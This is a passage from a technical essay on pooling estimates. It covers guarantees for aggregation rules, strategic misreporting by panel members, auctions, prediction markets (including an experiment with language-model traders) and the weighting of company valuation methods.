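Above a correlation of about 0.35, multiplying the average by 20/11 is worse than leaving it unchanged. The three language models that Spiro tested in 2026 had errors with a correlation of 0.77, so they probably belong in the lower half of the table.

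### What no rule can recover

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked what a pooling rule can guarantee when the user knows nothing about what information each expert has. They score a pooled forecast by how much it reduces expected squared error compared with the prior alone, divided by the reduction achievable with all the experts' information.

With no restrictions, the guarantee is zero. Suppose two experts each learn the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the question is whether the results differ (the "exclusive or" of the two). Each expert forecasts 0.5 whatever their toss shows. The two results together determine the answer, but the forecasts carry no information about it. Extremising 0.5 leaves it at 0.5, and pivoting doesn't help because each expert correctly predicts that the other will say 0.5.

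In the opposite case, each expert's information is worth less the more the user already knows, but these diminishing returns are not enough for a good guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden split a secret among $k$ experts so that any $r$ of them could reconstruct it and any $r-1$ would know nothing, with $r$ drawn at random. Each additional expert is then worth the same on average. But unless $r$ is 1, all the experts give the uninformative forecast, so no rule recovers more than $1/k$ of the available value, which is what picking one expert at random achieves.

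They therefore use a stronger condition, called projective substitutes. If two groups both learn one more expert's information, the first group must not become worse at predicting the second group's forecast. Under this condition, they prove the following guarantees:

| Experts | Random expert | Simple average | Average extremised away from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
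| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

For two experts, no rule can guarantee more than the second-to-last figure without knowing the prior, or more than the last figure if it knows the prior. For large $k$, the simple average guarantees about $1.87/k$ and extremising guarantees about $2.60/k$. The extremising multiple rises from 1.29 for two experts towards $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ as the number of experts grows.

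These guarantees shrink as experts are added, so they don't establish convergence. They shrink because the same multiple has to work for very different groups of experts. If θ is the sum of $k$ independent pieces and each expert knows a different one, the average's distance from the prior should be multiplied by $k$. If all the experts know the same thing, it should be multiplied by 1. The best compromise between these two cases is $2k/(k+1)$, which for ten experts achieves only about a third of the possible improvement over the prior in either case.

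A user who suspects that the experts' facts matter mainly in combination should ask for those facts as well as the estimates. One analyst may know that a company depends on a single supplier, and another may know that this supplier is about to close. Either fact alone might not change a valuation much, but together they could. Collecting the estimates before the analysts compare what they know keeps the estimates independent and still brings the facts together.

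## Pooling estimates from people with a stake in the result

Every rule so far treats the estimates as honest. Someone who is selling a company, or whose budget depends on a forecast, may report a number they don't believe, and the pooled estimate can then converge to the wrong value however good the weights are. Whoever pools the estimates can choose a rule that gives people less to gain from distorting their reports, or make them pay for being wrong, as auctions and prediction markets do.

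### Exaggerating to move the average

Five panel members value a company at 220, 235, 250, 260 and 285 million pounds, so the mean and the median are both 250. The member who says 285 wants the panel's figure to be as close to his own as possible. If he reports 460 instead, the total rises by 175 and the mean rises by 35, to 285. In a panel of $n$ people, a member must exaggerate by $n$ times the amount he wants to move the mean, so a bigger panel makes the lie easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

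The same lie leaves the median at 250, because 460 is still one of the two figures above it. He can move the median only by reporting less than 250, which would lower it.

If all five members adjust their reports this way and the panel takes the average, the result depends on which figures the panel accepts. Suppose it accepts figures from 0 to 1,000 million, and members keep changing their reports until nobody wants to change again. Those who find the average too high report 0, and those who find it too low report 1,000. The average settles at 260, with reports of 0, 0, 0, 300 and 1,000. If the panel accepts figures up to 2,000, the average settles at 285.

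Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's figure can ever move it towards their own estimate by misreporting. They prove that a rule that can't be manipulated must meet two conditions. The group's figure for a quantity may depend only on the members' estimates of that quantity, and it must not change when one more member adopts it. Averaging breaks the second condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and it rises when someone moves from 10 to 15. The median and the other quantiles meet both conditions. They also meet some slightly stricter ones, which together guarantee that nobody can manipulate the rule.

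This guarantee covers people who want the group's figure to match their own estimate, but a seller wants a high figure whatever they believe. Suppose the member who honestly estimates 220 owns shares in the company and reports 400. The median rises to 260, the next estimate up, and he can't push it any further, though he could push the mean as high as he liked. If three of the five own shares, they can push the median as high as they like too. The median therefore protects well against a few interested members but not against a majority, and it is somewhat less accurate than the mean when errors are normal.

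### Linked quantities

The median is harder to protect from manipulation when a panel estimates several quantities that depend on one another. The three experts' median GDP didn't equal the product of their median output per worker and their median number of workers. The obvious fix is to calculate GDP from those two medians.

This makes the figures consistent but lets an expert manipulate GDP. One of the three believes that output is €116,000 per worker and that there are 25 million workers, which gives a GDP of €2,900 billion. If he reports this honestly, the panel's GDP under the new rule is €2,756 billion, which he thinks is too low. If he instead reports 27.36 million workers, that becomes the median, because the others reported 26 and 39 million. At the median output of €106,000 per worker, the panel's GDP rises to €2,900 billion, which matches his own estimate.

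Dietrich and List prove that no repair avoids this kind of trade-off when constraints link three or more quantities. If a rule accepts every consistent set of estimates, always returns consistent figures, treats all members alike, and favours neither side when the group splits between two sets of estimates, then someone can manipulate it in some situation. They add that members may not do so, because they would have to know roughly what the others will report, and some people care about telling the truth. A panel that needs one figure can avoid the problem by voting only on that figure.

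### Auctions as pooling rules

In a sealed-bid auction of something worth the same to everyone, such as an oil field, the winning bid can converge to the true value as the number of bidders grows, even though nobody averages the estimates and every bidder hopes to pay as little as possible.

*On Competitive Bidding*, from 1975, examines the claim that the highest bidder for an oil and gas lease tends to be one who has overvalued it. Even if the estimates are right on average, those that win are too high, so bidders can't simply bid their estimates. The table shows how much too high the winning estimate is if each bidder's estimate of a company's value has an independent error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 million. The figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation of the highest estimate. Double-exponential errors have a density that falls off exponentially on both sides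 of zero, so very large errors are more common than with normal errors.

| Bidders | Excess of the highest estimate, normal errors (millions) | Double-exponential errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 ± 12 | 32 ± 18 |
| 1,000 | 65 ± 7 | 96 ± 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 97 ± 5 | 194 ± 18 |

A sensible bidder assumes their own estimate is the highest and subtracts the amount by which the highest estimate typically exceeds the true value. Competition then pushes the winning bid up towards this corrected figure. If the errors are normal, the scatter in the highest estimate shrinks as bidders join, so the corrected figure converges to the true value, but extremely slowly. The highest of a million estimates, once corrected, is about as accurate as the average of 16. If the errors are double-exponential, the scatter stays at 18 million however many people bid.

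In 1977 the economist Robert Wilson proved that, under certain conditions, the winning bid converges to the true value with probability one. Milgrom (1979), in *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, found the condition on bidders' information that is both necessary and sufficient for convergence in probability. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, state the condition in terms of $f(x\mid\theta)$, the density of an estimate $x$ when the true value is θ. For every pair of possible values $\theta' > \theta$,

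$$\sup_x \frac{f(x\mid\theta')}{f(x\mid\theta)} = \infty$$

In words, a high enough estimate must be able to favour the higher value over the lower one by any odds you like.

Suppose the company is worth either 250 or 270 million. With normal errors, the likelihood ratio of 270 to 250 for an estimate of $x$ million is $e^{(x-260)/20}$. An estimate of 300 favours 270 by about 7 to 1, one of 340 by 55 to 1 and one of 400 by about 1,100 to 1, so the condition holds. With double-exponential errors of the same size, every estimate above 270 favours 270 by 4.1 to 1. An extreme estimate is then no stronger evidence than a moderately high one, so the winning bid, which depends on a single extreme estimate, can't show which value is correct.

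*Revisiting the convergence theorem for competitive bidding in common value auctions* (Lee and Kim, 2022) gives a counterexample showing that the condition in Milgrom's theorem is not always necessary for convergence when the value can be any number in a range. The condition is necessary when the possible values are separated, such as whole pounds.

Selling more than one object relaxes the condition. In 1997 Pesendorfer and Swinkels analysed an auction of $k$ identical objects in which the $k$ highest bidders each get one and all pay the highest losing bid. They showed that the price converges to the true value if and only if both the number of objects and the number of losing bidders grow without limit. The price then depends on an estimate with many others above and below it, so it behaves like a quantile of all the estimates. In the double-exponential case with very many bidders, the estimate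 that sets the price has a standard deviation of 11 million with one object, 4.6 million with nine and 1.4 million with 99.

The "only if" part applies when each estimate carries limited evidence, as it does with double-exponential errors. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal errors, even the highest or lowest estimate alone eventually reveals the value. The pricing rule also matters, because in an auction of many objects where each winner gets one and pays their own bid, the price can stay biased even when both numbers grow.

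More bidders can even make a price less informative. Suppose the estimates are never too low, and their errors are exponentially distributed with a standard deviation of 20 million. If the winner of a single object pays the highest losing bid, the estimate behind the price has a standard deviation of 10 million with two bidders and 16 million with very many. The lowest estimates are the most accurate here, and adding bidders moves the price further from them. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that exponential errors are the only kind, up to a change of scale, for which extra bidders make the price less accurate for every number of objects.

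### Markets that score successive predictions

A prediction market can pay people directly for accuracy. Under a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, the sponsor opens with a prediction and traders take turns replacing it. When the true value comes out, each trader receives the score of their own prediction minus the score of the one they replaced. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) describes this mechanism as a scoring rule that traders share in sequence.

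Suppose the score is minus the squared error and the company turns out to be worth 250. The sponsor opens at 230, Ann moves the prediction to 245 and Bob moves it to 240. The scores are −400, −25 and −100, so Ann gains 375 points and Bob loses 75. The sponsor pays 300 points in total, the difference between the scores of the opening and closing predictions. A trader who thinks only about the current turn does best by announcing their honest expectation, because that minimises the expected squared error.

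Someone who profits elsewhere from a high price can still push it up, but has to pay to do so, and the next trader can earn money by pushing it back down. This correction doesn't always happen. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a field experiment in which researchers moved the prices of 817 prediction markets at random and could still see the effect 60 days later.

Traders who plan ahead may also hide what they know to profit from it later. In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that the price still converges to the true value if the security (the contract they trade) is separable, trading can go on for ever and the traders' pooled knowledge determines the value. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) stresses that how early traders reveal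 what they know depends on how their signals are related.

A security is separable if the traders can never all agree on a price while its value is still uncertain. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) gives an example of a security that isn't separable. A contract pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One trader knows whether the payment is even (0 or 2) or odd (1 or 3). Another knows whether it is extreme (0 or 3) or in the middle (1 or 2). Their combined information determines the payment exactly.

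Suppose the contract is worth 0. The trader who knows that its value is even expects $\frac14\times0+\frac34\times2 = 1.5$. If it were odd, he would expect $\frac34\times1+\frac14\times3$, which is also 1.5. The other trader also expects 1.5, whichever of her two facts is true. So both announce 1.5, neither learns anything from the other, and trading stops at 1.5 instead of the true value of 0.

The tie depends on the exact probabilities. If they were slightly different, honest announcements would differ in the second or third decimal place, and a perfectly careful trader could work out the value from that. Real traders would probably miss such a small difference. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, identifies a property that rules out such dead ends. Whenever the value is still uncertain, there must be a trader and a threshold such that the trader could learn in one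 situation that the value is below the threshold and in another that it is above. Neither trader in the example can ever do that. The property has to hold once the traders have stopped learning from one another, so a market designer can't easily check it at the start.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev let traders buy extra information. In the example, the trader who knows that the payment is even might buy a test that always comes up positive if the payment is 0 and half the time otherwise. After a positive result, he announces 1.2. The other trader knows that the payment is 0 or 3. She can rule out 3, because he would then have known that the payment was odd, learned nothing from the test, and announced 1.5. So she announces 0, which is correct, and profits from the test he paid for.

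They prove that if a security pays a different amount in every possible situation, then however knowledge is divided among the traders, the price converges to the true value in every equilibrium once the cost of information is low enough. As the cost falls, the average of the traders' opinions improves gradually, but the market changes suddenly from one that may get stuck to one that always converges.

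The price of some securities can get stuck at the wrong value however little a test costs, unless it is free. One example is a contract that pays 1 if two coin tosses differ and 0 otherwise, when each trader has seen one coin. If the traders are nearly sure that the tosses differ, the price is close to 1. A test could then improve their predictions only slightly, so nobody pays for one, and the price stays near 1 even when the tosses match.

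These theorems assume traders who don't mind risk. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026), a preliminary paper, argues that with most kinds of risk aversion the price loses information. If traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, and don't learn from the price, the price of a yes-or-no contract is the average of their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a price of 0.633, and so do three probabilities of 0.633. If the traders started from even odds and have independent evidence, the combined probability of yes is 0.90 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, but nobody can tell the two cases apart from the price. Under constant absolute risk aversion (willingness to take a given bet doesn't depend on wealth), the price averages log-odds instead and the problem disappears. Breugem's numerical solutions with three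 groups of traders indicate that some information stays hidden even when traders do learn from the price.

### An experiment with AI traders

Galanis tested Ostrovsky's theorem on language models. In each market, three agents traded in a fixed order for 3, 6 or 9 rounds, using a logarithmic market scoring rule. They traded on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million, which depended on three facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. The agents knew how the facts determined the answer and who knew which facts. In the first three versions, each agent knew one fact. In the Very Hard version, each agent knew the other two agents' facts but not its own.

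All four versions are separable, so rational traders should reach the right price in each. The log error is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's final price. It is 0 when that price is 1 and 0.69 when it is 0.5, and Galanis capped it at 34.5. The errors below come from regressions on the first 1,772 markets.

| Version | Answer is yes if | Facts | Typical log error (median) | Price of the correct answer | Average log error |
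|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| Medium | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.7 |
| Hard | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.30 | 0.74 | 7.8 |
| Very Hard | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.72 | 0.49 | 9.1 |

The averages are so much higher than the medians because some markets ended with almost all the probability on the wrong answer. In the Very Hard version, this happened in more than 19 per cent of markets.

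In the Easy version, the first agent sees a yes and should move the price to 0.75. The next agent infers that yes, adds its own and moves the price to 1. The Very Hard version takes much more reasoning. The first agent sees two yeses and should set the price at 0.5, because the answer depends on its own fact, which it can't see. The others can infer that it didn't see two noes, or it would have set the price at 0. The next agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the last agent's fact were a no, this agent would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The last agent can therefore conclude that all three facts are yes and set the price at 0. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about children who can see everyone's face but their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise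 it in the market.

Galanis ran the markets in January 2026 with eight models in twelve teams. He varied the opening price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), the number of rounds, whether agents could post public comments, and whether the prompt told them to maximise profit over the current round or over all rounds. As the theory predicts, none of these had a detectable effect on the average log error, although the opening price made some difference in the Very Hard version. With only twelve teams, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Another 1,728 markets, in which the agents first read a summary of the earlier results, did no better.

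Teams of more capable models had smaller average errors, mainly because fewer of their markets ended with a probability near 1 on the wrong answer. The typical market was hardly more accurate.

The agents' messages suggest that they did try to protect their information, but didn't plan ahead well. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. They revealed their facts most often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds, even in nine-round markets, where revealing a fact in round 6 could still cost the agent money. When an agent's own final turn fell in another round, it rarely revealed a fact then, though doing so would have cost it nothing.

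In April 2026 Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They did better than the January models in the three easier versions. In the Very Hard version, 16.7 per cent of their markets ended within 0.1 of the right price, against 18.7 per cent in January. More of the failed markets ended near 0.5, and fewer ended near certainty in the wrong answer.

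Human traders also leave information out of prices. Galanis cites a study of 664 laboratory markets in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. In games that require reasoning about what others know, most people take no more than two steps of reasoning.

### Reports that nobody can check

Sometimes a decision maker can't run a market and has to ask people with a stake in the result what they know. If their knowledge overlaps, comparing their reports exposes lies. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, in which each person holds a separate piece of information that nobody else can confirm.

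In a small version of their problem, a chief executive must decide whether to launch a product. A marketing manager knows how demand affects the launch's value, and a production manager knows how costs affect it. Each effect is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The launch is worth the sum of the two effects to the executive and 3 more than that to each manager, so both managers always want it. A single manager who knew both effects would always report whatever led to a launch, so the executive would learn nothing.

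With two managers, she can commit to never launching if the reports add up to less than 0, always launching if they add up to exactly 0, and launching with probability $\frac13$ if they add up to more. If a manager with neutral news is honest, the total is −1, 0 or +1 with equal chance, and he expects $\frac13(0 + 3 + \frac13\times4) \approx 1.44$. If he claims good news, the reported total is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and he expects $\frac13(2 + \frac13\times3 + \frac13\times4)$, which is also about 1.44. He gains nothing by exaggerating, and neither do managers with bad news.

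The executive's average payoff is 0.15, compared with 0 if she ignored the managers and 0.44 if she knew both facts. The rule works because exaggerating may push the total into the range where she usually refuses, and that happens when the other manager also has good news and the launch would be most valuable.

When very many people each hold a small piece of the information, the best rule is simpler. The decision maker accepts if the reported total is in a middle range and rejects if it is low or extremely high. She rejects extremely high totals, even though they are the most favourable, because honest people rarely produce them and liars produce them relatively often. Because of this threat of rejection, she never does as well as she would with all the facts, however large the group.

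This shortfall depends on the assumption that a larger group only divides a fixed amount of information into smaller pieces. Best and colleagues point out that if each new person brought additional information instead, a tiny fraction of a large group would be enough to identify the truth, and the effect of the conflict of interest would vanish as the group grew without bound. People who appraise the same company usually share much of their evidence, even when opposing sides have hired them, so a user can also check their reports against one another.

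## Combining several valuations of one company

Given much the same evidence, two appraisers can value a company very differently because there are several accepted valuation methods. Analysts, judges and tax officials often apply two or three of them and average the results.

### Four methods

Discounted cash flow (DCF) adds up the cash a company is expected to generate, counting each future year's cash at what it is worth today. If the company will produce $C$ next year, that amount grows at rate $g$ for ever, and investors require a return $k$, the value is $C/(k-g)$. A company that will produce 15 million pounds next year, growing at 3 per cent a year, is worth 250 million at a required return of 9 per cent, 300 million at 8 per cent and 214 million at 10 per cent. In practice, analysts forecast the first five to ten years individually and add a "terminal value" for everything after that.

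In the comparable companies method, the analyst finds similar listed companies, divides the market value of each by its profit, and multiplies the company's own profit by the average or median ratio. If the peers trade at ten times profit and the company earns 25 million, the estimate is 250 million. Net asset value is what the assets would fetch in a sale, minus the debts. The last method is to take the market price of all the company's shares.

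These methods don't always estimate the same θ. Net asset value suits a company that is about to close, and DCF suits one that will keep operating. Yee (2008), in *A Bayesian Framework For Combining Valuation Estimates*, points out that when a company is near liquidation, a valuation based on its earnings deserves no weight, even if it is accurate, because it estimates a different quantity.

### How far the valuations miss

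Kaplan and Ruback (1994), in *The Valuation of Cash Flow Forecasts*, studied 51 heavily debt-financed deals completed between 1983 and 1989. Their discounted cash flow (DCF) valuations, based on managers' forecasts, were within 10 per cent of market value on average. Individual valuations were less accurate. According to Yee, about half fell within 15 per cent of the transaction price, and DCF and comparables did about equally well. Gilson, Hotchkiss and Ruback did a similar study of companies emerging from bankruptcy, and only about 21 per cent of their comparables valuations came within 15 per cent of market value.

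If the errors are normal and unbiased, their standard error is about 22 per cent for ordinary deals, where half of them are within 15 per cent, and about 56 per cent for bankrupt companies, where only 21 per cent are. The buyer who assumed a standard error of 20 per cent was therefore realistic about ordinary deals but far too optimistic about bankrupt companies.

Researchers disagree about which valuation ratios work best. In *Equity Valuation Using Multiples*, Liu, Nissim and Thomas ranked ratios based on forecast earnings first, past earnings second and sales last, and this order held in almost every industry. Lie and Lie, whose study Yee also reviews, found that ratios based on assets beat those based on sales and earnings, especially for financial firms. They also found that accuracy varied greatly with a company's size, profitability and intangible assets, so weights that suit a bank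 may not suit a software firm.

All these studies measure accuracy against a market price and count every gap as the method's error. Because this assumes the price is exactly right, an analyst can't use the results to decide how much weight to give the price itself.

### Yee's rule

Yee (2004), in *Combining Value Estimates to Increase Accuracy*, argued that an analyst who relies on one method ignores the information in the others, and offered five rules of thumb for combining them. The 2008 article replaced these with a formula for three estimates: the market price $P$, an "intrinsic" value $V_I$ from DCF or net assets, and a comparables value $V_C$. In the notation used here,

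$$\theta = P + e, \qquad V_I = \theta + e_I, \qquad V_C = \theta + e_C$$

The three errors are normal with mean zero and standard errors $\sigma$, $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_C$. The error $e_I$ is independent of the other two, while $e$ and $e_C$ have a positive correlation $\rho$. Theorem 1 gives the weights that minimise the error variance:

$$\kappa_I = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2\sigma_C^2}{D}, \quad \kappa_C = \frac{\sigma\sigma_I^2(\sigma+\rho\sigma_C)}{D}, \quad \kappa_P = \frac{\sigma_C\sigma_I^2(\sigma_C+\rho\sigma)}{D}$$

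where $D$ is the sum of the three numerators. These are the covariance weights derived earlier, written out for three estimates.

As the error in one estimate shrinks to zero, its weight goes to 1 and the other two weights go to zero. If its error instead grows without limit, its weight goes to zero and the other two estimates split the total weight according to their precision and correlation. The price gets all the weight only if it has no error.

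Yee assumes that the analyst has already removed any bias from the valuations and does not cover how to do so. This is a strong assumption when valuers work for clients. *Valuation Disputes in Corporate Bankruptcy*, an examination of court opinions, documents pervasive and often self-serving errors in expert testimony.

### The sign of the correlation

Yee assumes that $\rho$ is positive because comparables rely on market prices and so are also affected by temporary market movements. But the error in the price is defined with the opposite sign from the error in comparables. Since $\theta = P + e$, a price that is too high has a negative $e$, while a comparables value that is too high has a positive $e_C$.

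Suppose investors become too keen on haulage companies. The prices of the company being valued and its peers are then too high, which makes the comparables value too high as well. In Yee's notation, $e$ is negative and $e_C$ is positive, which makes $\rho$ negative. A positive $\rho$ means that the comparables value tends to be too low when the price is too high.

The effect shows up in the variance of the pooled estimate, whose error is $-\kappa_P e + \kappa_I e_I + \kappa_C e_C$. Besides the contributions of the three separate errors, the variance contains one term for price and comparables together:

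$$-2\rho\,(\kappa_P\sigma)(\kappa_C\sigma_C)$$

When $\rho$ is positive, this term reduces the variance because the two errors offset each other. Yee describes this as comparables helping to "cancel out market noise". The algebra is correct, but the assumed sign contradicts the reason given for it. A user who thinks comparables inherit the market's mistakes can keep the theorem and enter a negative $\rho$.

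The sign changes the weights a lot. Write $r$ for the correlation between the errors of price and comparables when both are measured as estimate minus truth, so that $r = -\rho$. If all three standard errors equal $\sigma$, price and comparables deserve equal weights by symmetry, and their average has an error variance of $\sigma^2(1+r)/2$. The DCF error is independent of that average, so inverse-variance weighting gives DCF a weight of

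$$\kappa_I = \frac{(1+r)/2}{1+(1+r)/2} = \frac{1+r}{3+r}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ in Yee's formula, $r = -0.5$, so DCF gets a weight of 0.5/2.5 = 0.20 and comparables and price get 0.40 each. With the sign reversed, $r = 0.5$, so DCF gets 1.5/3.5 = 0.43 and the other two get 0.29 each. The table also gives the standard error of the pooled estimate when each valuation has a standard error of 20 per cent.

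| Correlation $r$ | DCF | Comparables | Price | Pooled standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (Yee's $\rho = 0.5$) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 8.9% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 13.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.0% |

If the true correlation is +0.5 and the analyst uses the weights in the top row, the standard error is 14.4 per cent, worse than the 13.3 per cent of a simple average. The analyst would also believe the standard error was only 8.9 per cent. This false confidence seems to me the more serious mistake, because a buyer may bid closer to the estimate than the evidence justifies.

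The two signs give the most different weights when the correlation is perfect. Yee shows that at $\rho = 1$ the errors of price and comparables cancel exactly, so those two figures determine θ and DCF gets no weight. If the errors instead move together and are equally large, a perfect correlation makes price and comparables the same number. There are then only two distinct estimates, so DCF should get half the weight.

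Yee's sign could be right in some markets. If investors sell the peers to buy the company, its price is too high while the comparables value is too low. I expect this to be less common than a mood that affects a whole industry, but none of the accuracy studies can settle this, because they assume the price has no error.

### The Delaware Block Method

American judges were weighting valuations long before anyone proposed a formula for the weights. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the leading US court for company disputes, developed the Delaware Block Method in the decades after the Great Depression, and by the 1970s nearly all American courts used it to value shares. The judge takes a weighted average of the market price, the net asset value, and the average earnings of the past five years multiplied by a factor, choosing the weights and the factor (usually between 5 and 15) case by case. Delaware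 required the method until 1983, when its Supreme Court allowed judges to consider newer methods such as discounted cash flow (DCF).

Suppose a company has a market price of 220 million, net assets of 300 million and average earnings of 24 million. If earnings are multiplied by a factor of 10, and the weights are 27 per cent on price, 46 per cent on net assets and 27 per cent on the earnings figure, the company's value is 262 million. A factor of 5 gives 230 million and a factor of 15 gives 295 million, so the factor can matter as much as the weights.

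Those weights are the averages across 12 cases from 1963 to 1980 that Yee tabulates. The weight judges gave to net assets ranged from zero in one case to 100 per cent in another, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Three judges chose exactly 25, 50 and 25 per cent.

Yee uses the averages to work out how reliable the judges must have thought each figure was. He rounds the weights to one half for net assets and one quarter each for price and earnings. Price and earnings must then be equally precise, and net assets must be exactly as precise as the average of the other two. Hence

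$$\sigma_I = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

Yee's version sets $r = -\rho$, which implies that at $\rho = 0.5$ the judges treated the standard error of net asset value as half that of the price. He concludes that they considered market prices significantly noisier than net assets. With the sign reversed, the ratio of the two standard errors is 0.87, which implies a much milder preference for net asset value, and at a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is 0.97.

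If the errors in price and earnings value had a correlation above about 0.7, the unrounded weights of 46 per cent on net assets and 27 per cent each on price and earnings value would imply that judges thought net asset value slightly *less* precise than price. The heavy weight on net assets could therefore reflect a sensible reluctance to count similar evidence twice.

Neither reading is very reliable. Yee warns that the sample is tiny and that the cases that reach court may involve more liquidations, or more companies with thinly traded shares, than usual. The judges also never said they were minimising a variance.

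### What experts can do with defensible choices

A judge who weights three methods still has to decide which side's version of each to use. When Dell's shareholders went to court over its buyout, the two sides' DCF valuations differed by about 28 billion dollars, or 126 per cent. *Validating Valuation* (Baker, Gelbach and Talley, 2026) tested how much of such a gap could come from ordinary choices that don't contradict any textbook.

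They used US company accounts and share prices from 2000 to 2020, leaving out financial firms, and drew 10,000 random combinations of a company and a date. They then pretended not to know each company's market value and estimated it from comparables. The analyst had four choices to make:

- which of two textbooks' lists of characteristics to use in judging similarity
- whether to use 5, 7 or 9 peers
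- which of two standard formulas to use for the distance between companies
- whether to take the mean or the median of the peers' ratios

That makes 24 defensible valuations. For the trucking firm Landstar in March 2018, they ranged from 3.8 to 9.7 billion dollars, while its market value was 4.5 billion. Some of the spread came from peers with tiny profits, because such peers inflate a mean but barely move a median. One had a market value more than 500 times its quarterly profit.

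Baker and colleagues assumed that each side's expert would want to look moderate, so the plaintiff's expert reported the second-highest valuation and the defendant's the second-lowest. Over the 10,000 cases, the plaintiffs' experts most often overvalued the company by about 25 per cent, and the defendants' experts most often undervalued it by about the same amount. The two experts would therefore often differ by about half the company's value without either breaking a rule.

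They also simulated a judge who asks for every valuation between the two experts' choices and takes the median. This removed the slant, and the errors centred on zero. But 10 per cent of the judge's figures were more than 40 per cent too low and 13 per cent were more than 40 per cent too high. Taking the median of up to 24 valuations still left errors this large because every valuation applied a ratio from the same small group of peers to the same profit figure.

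### Letting the data choose

Baker and colleagues propose replacing the expert's choices with a regression that weights the peers. The simplest version finds the weights on the peers' ratios that best reproduce the company's own ratio over the previous eight quarters, with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise. For Landstar, three versions of the regression gave estimates within 4.5 per cent of its ratio on the valuation date.

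The errors became smaller when the regression predicted market value directly instead of a ratio, and smaller again with daily instead of quarterly values. The best results came from daily returns, which are percentage changes in share prices. This version starts from the company's market value at the end of the last quarter and updates it using the returns of its peers and of the market. An ordinary regression on a simple average of the peers did about as well as the more elaborate ones. Baker and colleagues show these gains by plotting the errors as curves, but don't give a number for the spread.

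Part of the gain comes from an easier task. The regressions are fitted to the company's own share price, which the conventional method doesn't use, and they predict that same price at most 50 trading days later. If a share's price has a yearly standard deviation of 40 per cent, it typically moves by about 13 per cent in 25 trading days. Repeating the last price would then be much more accurate than the comparables valuations, but Baker and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their best method also can't value a private company, which has no share price, or show that the market has mispriced a listed one.

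The method is better suited to cases where the share price was informative until a takeover bid distorted it. Baker and colleagues apply it to DFC Global, a payday lender that agreed in 2014 to sell itself for $9.50 a share after its adviser had contacted more than 45 potential buyers. Some shareholders asked the Delaware court for a higher "fair value", which excludes gains from the merger itself.

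| Source | Dollars per share |
|---|---|
| Shareholders' expert (DCF) | 17.90 |
| Company's expert (average of DCF and comparables) | 7.94 |
| Agreed sale price | 9.50 |
| Judge | 10.21 |
| Regressions on quarterly market values | 13.59–15.08 |
| Regressions on daily market values | 6.98–9.74 |
| Regressions on daily returns | 8.04–9.19 |

Averaging the two experts' valuations would have given 12.92 dollars, 36 per cent above the sale price, because the shareholders' expert was much further from that price than the company's expert was. The judge instead gave equal weight to his own version of the DCF (13.07), the company's comparables figure (8.07) and the sale price. If the three had equal standard errors, Yee's weights with $\rho = 0.5$ would have given 9.64, and the weights with the sign reversed would have given 10.62. The judge later corrected an error in his DCF and changed its growth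 rate at the same time, which brought the result to 10.30. The state's Supreme Court found that the record did not support the new growth rate and sent the case back, and the parties settled.

The regressions give values from 6.98 to 15.08 dollars, a ratio of 2.2, nearly as wide as the gap between the experts. Someone free to choose among them could favour a client almost as much as the experts could. Baker and colleagues reply that a judge can ask each side to show how well its model predicts values it was not trained on, and give more weight to the better model. The models that use daily returns do best on that test. Baker and colleagues prefer a value of around 10 dollars, but all three daily-return models give less. An early draft of the article, *Valuation Follies*, gives the three models' weighted average as 8.77 dollars.

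### Why a few methods cannot converge

A combination of three or four valuations can't converge to the true value, even with perfect weights, because the number of valuations doesn't grow. If four methods had independent, unbiased errors of 20 per cent, the standard error of their average would stay at 10 per cent unless another method were added.

In practice the methods also share inputs. Baker and colleagues point out that analysts often use peer companies within a DCF to set the discount rate, the cash forecasts and the terminal value. A terminal value based on peers' ratios makes the DCF estimate depend on market sentiment, though Yee treats the two as independent. (The appendix to Yee's 2008 article gives weights for a correlated DCF error, with the same reversed sign.) Comparables and DCF may also use the same forecast of the company's profits, which the investors who set the share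 price may have read too.

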